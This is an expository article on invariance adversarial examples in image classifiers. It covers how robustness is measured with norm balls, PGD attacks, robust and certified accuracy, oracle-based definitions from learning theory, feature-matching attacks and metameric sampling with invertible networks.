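# Invariance adversarial examples: when the true label changes and the classifier's answer does not

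## Small perturbations and the assumption that they keep the label

An invariance adversarial example is an input that someone has altered enough to change its correct label, but that a machine-learning classifier still gives the old label. For example, a classifier may still answer "3" after someone has drawn over a handwritten 3 until anyone would read it as a 5. In an ordinary adversarial example, the classifier's answer changes although the correct label does not. Researchers built their standard attacks, defences and benchmarks around the ordinary kind, and most of that work assumes that a small enough change to an input does not change its correct label.

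### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel for colour, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. From these it computes a score, called a logit, for each class on a fixed list, and it predicts the class with the largest logit. For example, a digit classifier computes ten logits and predicts "3" if the logit for "3" is the highest, even if only by a small margin.

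Training needs a finer measure of error than right or wrong. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. It is close to zero when p is close to 1 and rises as p falls. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss over many labelled pictures. An attacker can use the same method to increase the loss, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the picture instead.

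In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network output a wrong label of their choosing. They found a barely visible one for every sample they tried. For AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, they printed randomly chosen pictures whose altered versions look just like the originals but are all classified as "ostrich". The result was surprising given their explicit assumption that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Later in the paper they wrote more carefully that tiny perturbations "do not normally" change the class, which, importantly, allows for exceptions.

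In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that invisible changes can greatly alter a network's output because their small effects add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m. If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, the score rises by εmn. No value moves by more than ε, but the shift in the score grows with the number of values, and a colour photograph at a typical network's input size contains about 150,000 of them.

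### How large is a small change?

Researchers usually test on three collections of labelled pictures. MNIST contains handwritten digits in greyscale, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains tiny colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). ImageNet has much larger photographs in a thousand classes.

Researchers measure how far an altered picture lies from its original by reducing the list of pixel changes, written Δ, to one number, called a norm. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed (it is not strictly a norm, but it is usually called one). The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Some work also uses L1, the sum of the absolute changes. A change can be large by one of these measures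 and small by another, as two changes to an MNIST digit show.

| Change to a 784-pixel digit | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 20 pixels from black to white | 20 | √20 ≈ 4.5 | 1 |
| Shift every pixel by 0.1 | 784 | 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 | 0.1 |

The overall shift is about 39 times as large as the twenty-pixel change when measured by L0, but only a tenth as large when measured by L-infinity. A human reader would hardly notice the shift, which makes the digit slightly greyer, but would see twenty adjacent white pixels as a pen stroke.

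A norm ball of radius ε is the set of all inputs within distance ε of a given input. The L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around a digit contains the grey shift and excludes the pen stroke, and the L0 ball of radius 20 does the opposite. In so many dimensions, a ball can also contain larger changes than its radius suggests. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 on MNIST still excludes the pen stroke, which changes each of its pixels by 1, but it contains changes with an L2 size of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, nearly twice that of the stroke.

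That radius, 0.3 in L-infinity, is the usual one for MNIST. For CIFAR-10 it is 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses 4/255 in L-infinity, while work on mathematical guarantees often uses L2 radii of 36/255 or 1, and *LipNeXt* (2026) reports both. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calculates that an L2 change of 1 could move one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

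There is a good argument that very small perturbations must keep the label. An ordinary digital image stores 8 bits per pixel and so discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that it makes no sense for a classifier to react to differences too fine for the image format to record. But a radius of 8/255 is eight times that threshold, and 0.3 is about 76 times. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a separate argument for MNIST in a footnote. Its pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, so a classifier ought to cope with perturbations in a range of width 0.5 (0.25 up or down), and people read the perturbed digits without difficulty. This argument is reasonable, but it only covers changes of up to 0.25, and the perturbed digits came from an attack designed to fool a network rather than to draw a different digit.

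Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The ball around a 3 then overlaps the ball around a 7, and no classifier can give the right answer throughout both. So the assumption holds at 1/255 and fails past 0.5, and the radii in common use lie between these values.

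### Searching the ball

The standard way to look for an adversarial example inside a norm ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the basis of both attack and defence. For an L-infinity ball around a picture x with label y, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss for label y.
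3. Move every pixel a small fixed step in its direction.
4. Wherever a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the edge of the ball (this is the projection). Then return to step 2.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used 10 steps of 2/255 for training on CIFAR-10. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single large step, and even that cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

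PGD succeeds when the predicted class is no longer y. No step checks what the altered picture shows.

### Where the assumption enters

The quantity that the whole field tries to reduce is the robust error. For a classifier f and a radius ε, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write it in essentially this form:

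robust error = E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + Δ) ≠ y } ]

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the prediction on the altered picture differs from y, and 0 otherwise. The maximum runs over every change in the ball, so the picture counts as an error if even one change makes the prediction differ from y. E averages the result over pictures and labels drawn from the data.

For every Δ in the ball, the formula compares the prediction on x + Δ with y, the label someone gave to x. Nobody has labelled x + Δ, so the comparison relies on the assumption that y is still correct. Suppose x shows a 3. If x + Δ still shows a 3, the comparison is fair. If x + Δ now shows a 5, a classifier that answers "5" adds to its robust error, while one that answers "3" does not. Removing the assumption would require comparing the prediction with the correct label of x + Δ, which would mean asking a person about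 each altered picture.

Tramèr and colleagues state the assumption that small perturbations keep the label directly below their definition of the ordinary adversarial example. Croce and colleagues write that RobustBench takes its radii from earlier literature, where researchers chose them so that "the true label should stay the same". Here Croce and colleagues are describing the purpose of the radii, not reporting a check that the label does stay the same.

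**Robust accuracy** is the share of test pictures on which the classifier keeps the original label throughout the ball. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of any useful size, so researchers attack each picture and count the pictures on which the attack fails. This gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed on more of them. Weak attacks have made many defences look more robust than they are. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four complementary attacks into AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, a version of it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed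 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The strongest on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and an accuracy of 93.6% on unaltered pictures. The 30 ImageNet models at 4/255 had an average robust accuracy of 46.69%. All these robust accuracies count the pictures on which the prediction still matched the original label after the attack.

In **adversarial training**, PGD finds perturbations of each batch of pictures that raise the current network's loss, and the network then trains on the perturbed pictures with their original labels. This is a min-max problem, in which the inner maximization finds the worst Δ in the ball and the outer minimization finds weights that keep the loss low even there. Mądry and colleagues obtained an MNIST network with 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under their strongest attack at radius 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% on clean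 pictures and 45.8% under attack at radius 8/255. Progress since then has taken a great deal of computing; Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images to reach 74% on AutoAttack. Goodfellow and colleagues had already acknowledged that adversarial training replaces the human labeller with a rule that "copies labels from nearby points". Where the copied label is wrong, training pushes the network towards the wrong answer.

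**Certified robustness** replaces the search with a proof that the prediction is constant throughout the ball. One method, interval bound propagation, takes the range of values each pixel can have inside the ball and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer to get a range for each logit. If the lowest possible logit for the predicted class exceeds the highest possible logit for every other class, no change within the ball can alter the prediction. The ranges widen as they pass through the network, so the method may fail to certify a picture even when its prediction is constant throughout the ball. Certified accuracy, the share of test pictures with both a correct prediction and a proof, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

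Randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, works differently. It classifies many copies of the picture with random Gaussian noise added and takes the most common answer. If the top class wins with probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the answer is constant within an L2 radius of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R comes to about 0.64. Since the probabilities are estimates from sampling, the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with certainty. On ImageNet this gave a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5.

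Proving that a network resists all perturbations within a given radius is much harder than showing that it withstands a particular attack. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) describe an adversarially trained MNIST network that kept 93.83% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 0.3, yet their verification software could not certify any of the first ten digits within 1,000 seconds each. Networks they trained specifically for certification reached 93.98% certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.3, but only 35.84% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the best method in their comparison reached 40.39%.

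Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest point where the *predicted* class changes, which may not be where the correct class changes. They imagine a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. Every input would receive a certificate, but the classifier would be useless because it could not distinguish between classes.

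All of these tools favour a classifier whose answer stays the same throughout the ball, which is right wherever the correct label also stays the same. But Tramèr and colleagues show a 5 that is only twenty pixels away from a real 3, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of the attacked CIFAR-10 images in their tests no longer fit their labels. When the ball around a picture contains an image of a different class, training a classifier to keep its answer throughout the ball rewards it for mislabelling that image.

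## Two kinds of error, defined against a source of true labels

Researchers judge a classifier's answer on an altered, unlabelled picture by assuming an **oracle**, a function that returns the true label of any input. In practice, the oracle for pictures is a group of people, and the true label is the answer most of them give. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced invariance adversarial examples, and its oracle can be either a human decision-maker or the unknown labelling rule assumed in learning theory.

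Most possible inputs are not pictures of anything. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image has a random brightness, the result is static, and a person would say it shows no digit. Tramèr and colleagues give their oracle O an extra label for such inputs, the "garbage class" ⊥, so O maps every input either to one of the C classes, numbered 1 to C, or to ⊥. The classifier f must always pick one of the C classes. The oracle can also label inputs that no dataset would contain. For example, people can agree on what a 3 with twenty edited pixels shows, even though nobody collecting handwriting samples would come across one.

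Given an oracle O, a classifier f makes an error on any input x to which O assigns a class and for which f(x) ≠ O(x). This definition does not depend on where x came from. Distinguishing sensitivity errors from invariance errors requires comparing x with a second input, the original.

### Two definitions of an invariance error

In Jacobsen and colleagues' definition, G can be the classifier's final answer, its logits, or the output of any of its internal layers. An input x* is an invariance adversarial example of x if

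G(x*) = G(x) and O(x*) ≠ O(x).

The pre-image of x is the set of inputs that share its output under G, so x* is an input in this set that belongs to a different class from x. x* may lie at any distance from x. If two inputs give the same output at one layer, they give the same output at every later layer, including the final answer.

Tramèr and colleagues start from an input x that the classifier labels correctly, so f(x) = O(x). They call x* an ε-bounded invariance adversarial example of x if it meets three conditions.

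1. f(x*) = f(x).
2. O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) ≠ ⊥.
3. ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

This version considers only the final answer, and it requires x* to be near x and to show a definite class other than x's. Tramèr and colleagues added the distance bound because the unbounded definition is too easy to satisfy when only final answers are compared. Suppose a classifier labels an unaltered MNIST test image of a 5 as a 3. Without a bound, this 5 is an invariance adversarial example of every 3 that the classifier gets right. Any imperfect classifier would have such examples, and counting them would only measure its ordinary error rate.

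This shortcut doesn't work at an internal layer. The misclassified 5 gets the same final answer as a given 3, but it is very unlikely to produce the same ten logits. So the unbounded definition works well for the internal layers that Jacobsen and colleagues were interested in, but a definition based on final answers needs a bound.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper with some of the same authors, came between these two papers. It still allowed any layer and any distance, but required that an algorithm create x* from x. This requirement is meant to exclude natural mistakes, but it is weak because an algorithm could look up a misclassified 5 and return it.

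### What robust accuracy counts

When a picture that the classifier gets right is changed within the norm ball, its true label may stay the same or change to another class, and so may the prediction.

| | True label stays | True label changes to another class |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction stays | Correct answer (robust accuracy: right) | Invariance adversarial example (robust accuracy: right) |
| Prediction changes | Sensitivity adversarial example (robust accuracy: wrong) | Correct answer, if the new prediction is the new label (robust accuracy: wrong) |

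Robust accuracy depends only on the row. In the left-hand column this gives the correct verdict both times. In the right-hand column it rewards the invariance error and penalises the correct answer, as with the 3 that becomes a 5. (A classifier that answers "6" to the new 5 loses a point too, which it deserves, though not for the reason the test gives.)

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, write that robust accuracy measures "stability rather than correctness". They illustrate this with an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip. Some large changes, such as noise or blur, leave the rose hip recognisable, but another change of the same L-infinity size turns the photograph into a picture of a different class. A classifier that is stable against all changes of that size must still label that picture a rose hip.

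The two errors also correspond to the two types of error in statistics. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats "3" as positive and every other digit as negative. A sensitivity adversarial example of a 3 is then a false negative, or Type II error, because the picture still shows a 3 but the classifier labels it as another digit. An invariance adversarial example is a false positive, or Type I error.

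Tang and colleagues use a small example to explain why the two errors can have separate causes. Each input consists of three measurements, and the oracle decides the class from the first and second. The first and third also happen to separate the classes in the training data, and the classifier learns to use those two, which is enough to get every training example right. Changing the third measurement can then alter the prediction without changing the true label, and changing the second can alter the true label without changing the prediction. The first error comes from using an unnecessary feature and the second from ignoring a necessary one, so training the classifier to ignore the third measurement would not make it use the second.

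### One mistake seen from two reference pictures

One objection is that the starting picture shouldn't matter. If x* shows a 5 and the classifier says "3", the classifier has made one mistake, whichever picture x* was made from.

Jacobsen and colleagues grant much of this in their 2018 paper. They write that when distance is unlimited, the same input can be an example of either kind, depending on the choice of reference. Suppose a real 3 that the classifier gets right is edited into x*, which people read as a 5 but the classifier still labels a 3. Which kind of example x* is depends on whether it is compared with the original 3 or with a real 5 that the classifier also gets right.

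- Going from the 3 to x*, the true label changes from 3 to 5 and the prediction stays at "3". This is an invariance error.
- Going from the 5 to x*, the true label stays at 5 and the prediction changes from "5" to "3". This is a sensitivity error.

*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) raises a similar puzzle about whether an original that the classifier gets wrong should count as the "adversarial" point relative to a neighbour that it gets right. The paper leaves the question open and uses the usual definition, which requires the classifier to get the original right.

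Tang and colleagues respond to the objection by saying that turning one kind of attack into the other requires a second starting example. This is true, but it is a weak response, because anyone testing a classifier has a whole dataset of starting examples. A better response is that the two starting examples may be at different distances from the input the classifier gets wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues' edited 5, x*, differs from its original 3 in twenty pixels. Suppose, for illustration, that it differs in 90 pixels from the nearest 5 in the test set that the classifier gets right. At an L0 radius of 25, x* is inside the ball around the 3 but outside the ball around every such 5, so it is an invariance adversarial example but not a sensitivity adversarial example of anything in the test set. The standard test misses this mistake. A search around the 3 may find x*, but the classifier still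 predicts "3" there, so the test counts the prediction as correct. A search within the same radius of the 5 can't reach x*.

If the tester raised the radius to 90, the search around the 5 could find the mistake. But the balls around the other test digits would also grow and take in many more pictures of other digits, on which the test penalises correct answers. This problem does not arise if every picture in every ball keeps its original label, because, as Tramèr and colleagues note, invariance adversarial examples then exist only at distances greater than ε.

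The choice of starting point can matter even without a distance bound. A 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues studied an artificial task with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3. The task is to identify which sphere a point lies on. The classifier estimates the point's distance from the centre using all but ten coordinates, and labels the point "outer" if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Ten coordinates rarely account for much of the distance, so it classifies nearly 100% of test points correctly.

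The classifier misclassifies outer points that have an unusually large part of their length in the ten ignored coordinates, because these look closer to the centre than they are. An attacker can start elsewhere on the outer sphere and shift length into the ignored coordinates until the answer changes to "inner". This is a sensitivity error, since the point never leaves the outer sphere. An attacker can also cause an invariance error by starting on the inner sphere and adding length in the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, while the answer stays "inner". Neither attack works in reverse, because ignoring coordinates can't make a point look further from the centre. Someone who started only from inner points and looked only for changed predictions would therefore find nothing wrong with this classifier.

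### Definitions from learning theory

Learning theorists, who study what an algorithm can learn from a limited number of labelled examples, ran into the same difficulty. They write c for the true rule, which serves as the oracle, and h for the rule the algorithm has learned. The inputs are often strings of bits, and distance is the number of bits flipped.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted existing definitions of adversarial risk by what they compare with h(x′), the prediction on the altered input. The *prediction change* definition uses the original prediction, h(x). The *corrupted instance* definition uses the original true label, c(x), and the *error region* definition uses the true label of the altered input, c(x′). Under each definition, adversarial risk is the probability that a random x has some x′ within the allowed distance for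 which the two values differ.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, study the last two under other names. Their "constant in the ball" risk is the corrupted-instance risk, and their "exact in the ball" risk is the error-region risk. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, propose a further definition. They start from an input that the classifier gets right and count a changed prediction as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the altered input its old label. Applied to the 3 that someone has edited into a 5, the definitions give these verdicts:

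| Definition | Classifier still answers "3" | Classifier answers "5" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | No error | Error |
| Corrupted instance (constant in the ball) | No error | Error |
| Suggala and colleagues | No error | No error |
| Error region (exact in the ball) | Error | No error |

Only the error-region definition is correct in both cases. It counts any wrong answer in the ball, so it includes both kinds of error but does not distinguish between them. In practice, researchers measure the corrupted-instance version of robust error.

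According to Diochnos and colleagues, all three of their definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original inputs and nearby inputs have the same true label ("truth proximity"). *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) formally defines "label preserving" perturbations and remarks that other work usually assumes implicitly that perturbations preserve the label.

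If nearby inputs can have other labels, the definitions give different risks even for a perfect classifier. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping a bit in any of those positions changes the true label, and a classifier that has learned the rule perfectly changes its answer to match. Its constant-in-the-ball risk is therefore 100% for an attacker who can flip a single bit, but its exact-in-the-ball risk is zero.

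The opposite failure, in which a poor classifier looks robust, appears in Diochnos and colleagues' study of monotone conjunctions. These are rules that output "yes" only when every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose inputs have 100 bits and the true rule lists 20 of them, so only about one random input in a million is a "yes". A learner that starts with all 100 bits on its list, and removes a bit only when a "yes" example contradicts it, will probably still have all 100 after a few thousand examples. It will then output "no" for almost every input and almost always be correct.

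In a random input, about 50 of the 100 bits are 0. An attacker would have to flip all of them to change the learned rule's answer, so the rule withstands about 50 flips under the prediction-change definition. But only about 10 of the 20 bits that matter are 0, and flipping those makes the true answer "yes" while the learned rule still outputs "no". The average distance to an error is therefore about 10 flips. The errors that the prediction-change definition does not count are invariance errors.

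Robust learning becomes much harder under the error-region definition. Gourdeau and colleagues consider data in which the first two bits are always equal. The true label is given by one of these bits, but no amount of such data is enough to determine which. Suppose the true rule uses the first bit and the algorithm has learned to use the second. The classifier has perfect accuracy on unaltered data, but one flip is enough to cause either kind of error. If both bits start at 1, flipping the first changes only the true label, and flipping the second changes only the prediction.

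If the true rule is chosen at random from these two, any algorithm has an average exact-in-the-ball risk of at least one half. Gourdeau and colleagues extend the argument to every nontrivial class of rules. If the data may follow any distribution, no algorithm can learn such a class robustly from a sample of reasonable size, even when the attacker can flip only one bit. They still prefer the exact-in-the-ball definition. Gourdeau's later thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), notes that researchers have studied it much less than the constant-in-the-ball definition.

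Suggala and colleagues addressed other researchers' claim that no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust, which seemed odd because people are both. They traced the conflict to the usual definition of adversarial risk, which penalises a classifier for changing its answer when the true label has changed. They proved that, with those cases excluded, the classifier with the best possible ordinary accuracy also minimises a weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial risk, provided that the reference classifier is also the best possible.

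This is a good argument for not penalising the classifier that answers "5", but the definition also does not penalise the one that answers "3". Ordinary accuracy does not catch that error either, because it covers only inputs that occur in the data, and edited digits do not. Muthukumar and colleagues also reserve the word "adversarial" for changes that keep the true label. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) requires the prediction to stay constant around x for as far as the best possible classifier's does, but does not penalise it for staying constant further. All three proposals remove the unfair penalty in the table's lower right-hand cell but do not count the invariance errors in the upper right.

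### Can people serve as an oracle?

The definitions above treat the true label as a single answer, but people can disagree about what a picture shows. The CIFAR-10H dataset records how human judgments divided on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Zhang and Evans (2021) used it in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* and found that the pictures classifiers get wrong tend to have more uncertain labels, and that this tendency grows as classifiers become more accurate. Such disagreement is a problem for measuring invariance errors, because we would expect people to disagree about a picture partway between a 3 and a 5.

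One remedy is to require a clear majority. Tramèr and colleagues count a label as changed only if at least 70% of their labellers agree on the new one. If 60% read an edited digit as a 5 and 40% as a 3, the label does not count as changed. This threshold makes a reported invariance error more convincing but leaves some pictures without a settled label. Gourdeau and colleagues acknowledge that the constant-in-the-ball definition has an advantage here, because it uses only the recorded label of the original and so still makes sense when no single true rule exists.

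Other inputs have no label at all. Borji's *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reverses the usual attack by pushing a picture at least a given L2 distance from the original while keeping the loss for the original label low. At a distance of 16 on CIFAR-10, objects turn into coloured noise, yet the attacked network gave the original label every time, with nearly full confidence. A separately trained network, used as a stand-in for human viewers, recognised only 48.5% of these pictures. Another network is a poor substitute for a person, and Borji's test on people had only five participants, though it also found a gap between them and the attacked network.

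Tramèr and colleagues' definition excludes pictures that people can no longer recognize, because the oracle returns ⊥ for them. Jacobsen and colleagues' original oracle has no such output and would have to assign a class to the noise. Excluding these pictures seems fair when a classifier has no "none" output, and Muthukumar and colleagues similarly require no correct answer outside the set of inputs that have labels. But the exclusion means that a count of invariance errors omits cases where a classifier labels static as a cat with full confidence.

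The most practical objection to the exact-in-the-ball risk is the amount of labelling it requires. To compute it, one needs the true labels of inputs of one's own choosing, and learning theorists call requests for such labels membership queries. Mu and Lim put the number of neighbours of a single MNIST image at over 10^200. Even labelling only the pictures that an attack visits would be a lot of work. A 40-step PGD attack on the 10,000 MNIST test digits produces 400,000 altered pictures, so with ten labellers for each, testing one classifier would take four million judgments, compared with none for the standard test.

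Researchers have tried to get labels with less human effort. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) first took labels from the algorithm that generated their altered digits. These were unreliable, so they had ten people label 500 of the pictures and used the most common answer for each. Chowdhury and Urner estimate that a training example's label extends up to half the distance to the nearest example with a different label. This method uses only existing labels, so if the training set contains nothing like the edited 5, the estimate can be far too large.

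Diochnos and colleagues answer the objection by separating what an error is from how to estimate it. Without the true labels of altered inputs, a tester can estimate error by checking whether the prediction changes or whether it differs from the original label. These approximations are good where small changes preserve the true label, but checking that they do still requires an oracle.

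## Giving one image the internal representation of another

Two pictures that a classifier labels the same usually produce different numbers in its internal layers. But for ordinary image networks, researchers can construct pairs whose internal numbers nearly match, even when they start from pictures as different as a car and a dog. It is less clear whether these pairs are evidence of too much invariance or too much sensitivity.

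### Three nested pre-images

Let F_i(x) be the output of a network's i-th layer for a picture x, F(x) its logits and D(x) its final class. In their 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues define a pre-image of x for each of these, and the three sets are nested:

{x* : F_i(x*) = F_i(x)} ⊆ {x* : F(x*) = F(x)} ⊆ {x* : D(x*) = D(x)}

(The second inclusion sign is reversed in the paper.) Two images that match at one layer also match at every later layer, but they may differ at earlier ones. With three classes, for example, the logits (4, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0) differ, but both select the first class. So a match at an internal layer is harder to find than a match in the final answer, and if we fail to find one, we learn nothing about the two larger sets.

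A digit classifier reduces 784 pixel values to ten logits, and no continuous function can do that without giving some different inputs the same output. Many networks also discard information along the way, for example by setting every negative value in a layer to zero. Much of this invariance is useful, because a digit classifier should ignore pen thickness. It becomes excessive when a pre-image contains pictures of another class.

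### A car with the features of a dog

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced the attack now known as feature matching. It takes a source image I_s, such as a car, and a guide image I_g, such as a dog. With φ_k(I) for the output of layer k, the attack looks for the image I that solves

minimise ‖φ_k(I) − φ_k(I_g)‖² subject to ‖I − I_s‖∞ < δ

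No pixel of the car image may change by more than δ, so the result still looks like the car, but its features at layer k should be as close as possible to the dog's. This means matching thousands of numbers at once, whereas PGD only has to change the label.

Sabour and colleagues mostly used δ = 10 on the scale of 255 brightness levels, slightly more than the usual CIFAR-10 radius. Their main network was Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet, and they attacked layers at several depths. The deepest was FC7, which has 4,096 values and comes just before the logits. They measured success by dividing the altered image's distance from the guide by the source's original distance from it, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no progress. They also repeated the attack on untrained networks with random orthonormal weights.

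| Layer | Weights | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 (early) | Trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Conv2 (early) | Random | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| FC7 (late) | Trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| FC7 (late) | Random | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

At layer FC7, an almost invisible change to the source image removed 88% of its distance to the guide image. The attack does not use labels, but in a test on 100 random pairs, Caffenet gave 95% of the altered images the guide's label and none the source's. Five other networks gave the guide's label to between 97% and 100% of the altered images.

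The altered images' features also resembled those of natural images. In 71% of cases on Caffenet, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest training images at FC7. The features of adversarial images made only to change the label did not resemble natural ones in this way. A defender who looked for unusual activations at FC7 would therefore have trouble spotting a feature-matched image.

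The random-weight results suggest that training is not the main cause. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for ordinary adversarial examples, that many small linear effects add up, also seems insufficient. When Sabour and colleagues solved the same problem on a linear approximation of the network around the source image, the distance between the altered image's representation and the other image's never fell below 80% of its original value.

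On handwritten digits and other low-resolution images, the attack succeeded only in some cases. In others, Sabour and colleagues had to raise δ until traces of the guide became visible.

### Which error is it?

As with the edited 5, the type of adversarial example depends on the reference picture. The altered image is a sensitivity adversarial example relative to the car and, under Jacobsen and colleagues' definition, an invariance adversarial example relative to the dog (apart from the small remaining distance between their representations). Tramèr and colleagues' definition would count only the sensitivity example at any ordinary radius, because the altered image is within 10/255 of the car and very far from the dog.

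The sensitivity interpretation fits the experiment better. The attack works because tiny changes to the pixels move the features a long way. If an attacker can move a network's features almost anywhere by making invisible changes to an image of a car, the attacker can also make them match the features of an image of a dog. That match does not show that the network overlooks the difference between dogs and cars in other circumstances.

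Gradually turning the dog into something else while the network's output stayed fixed throughout would be more direct evidence of invariance. Such changes are hard to find with an ordinary network, so Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that makes them easy to find.

### Metameric sampling

Their *fully invertible RevNet* has as many outputs as inputs, and anyone who has all the outputs can compute the input exactly. Each layer processes its values in two parts. In the simplest version, a layer receives two numbers (a, b) and outputs (a, b + g(a)), where g can be any function. To undo the layer, one computes g(a) from the first output and subtracts it from the second to recover b. A network made of such layers can be run backwards one layer at a time.

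The network uses only some of its outputs to classify. An MNIST network has 784 outputs, of which ten are the logits, written z_s. The other 774 play no part in the decision. Jacobsen and colleagues call them nuisance variables, written z_n, because they ought to contain only irrelevant details such as handwriting style. The procedure for combining two pictures, A and B, is short:

1. Run A through the network and keep its logits, z_s.
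2. Run B through the network and keep its nuisance variables, z_n.
3. Join the two into one full set of outputs.
4. Run the network backwards on this set to get a new picture.

A toy network that takes two-pixel pictures shows how this works. Let g(a) = a², and let the second output be the only logit. Picture A = (1, 6) gives the outputs (1, 7), and picture B = (2, 1) gives (2, 5). Combining A's logit, 7, with B's nuisance value, 2, and running the layer backwards gives a = 2 and b = 7 − 4 = 3. The new picture (2, 3) has exactly the same logit as A.

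Jacobsen and colleagues call the results *metamers*, a term from the study of perception for physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. A metamer has A's logits by construction, but on both MNIST and ImageNet it looked like B. On ImageNet, all 1,000 logits, and therefore all class probabilities, stayed the same while the visible content changed completely. The pictures were close to natural photographs, with occasional coloured artefacts.

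This classifier was about as accurate as two widely used networks of the time. Its top-1 error on ImageNet (the share of pictures for which its first choice was wrong) was 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18. ResNet-50 did better, at 24.7%.

One might object that 1,000 logits could never fix the appearance of a picture with about 150,000 values. But they would only need to fix its class, and the class changed too. A further experiment on MNIST shows why. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on the nuisance variables alone, and its test error was 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the logits. So the supposedly irrelevant variables contained everything needed to identify the digit. (The same paper proposes a loss function that removes this information from them.)

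The method also produces a path from one digit to another, which feature matching did not. Jacobsen and colleagues moved a digit's nuisance variables in small steps towards those of another digit, keeping the logits identical at every step. The picture turned from the first digit into the second.

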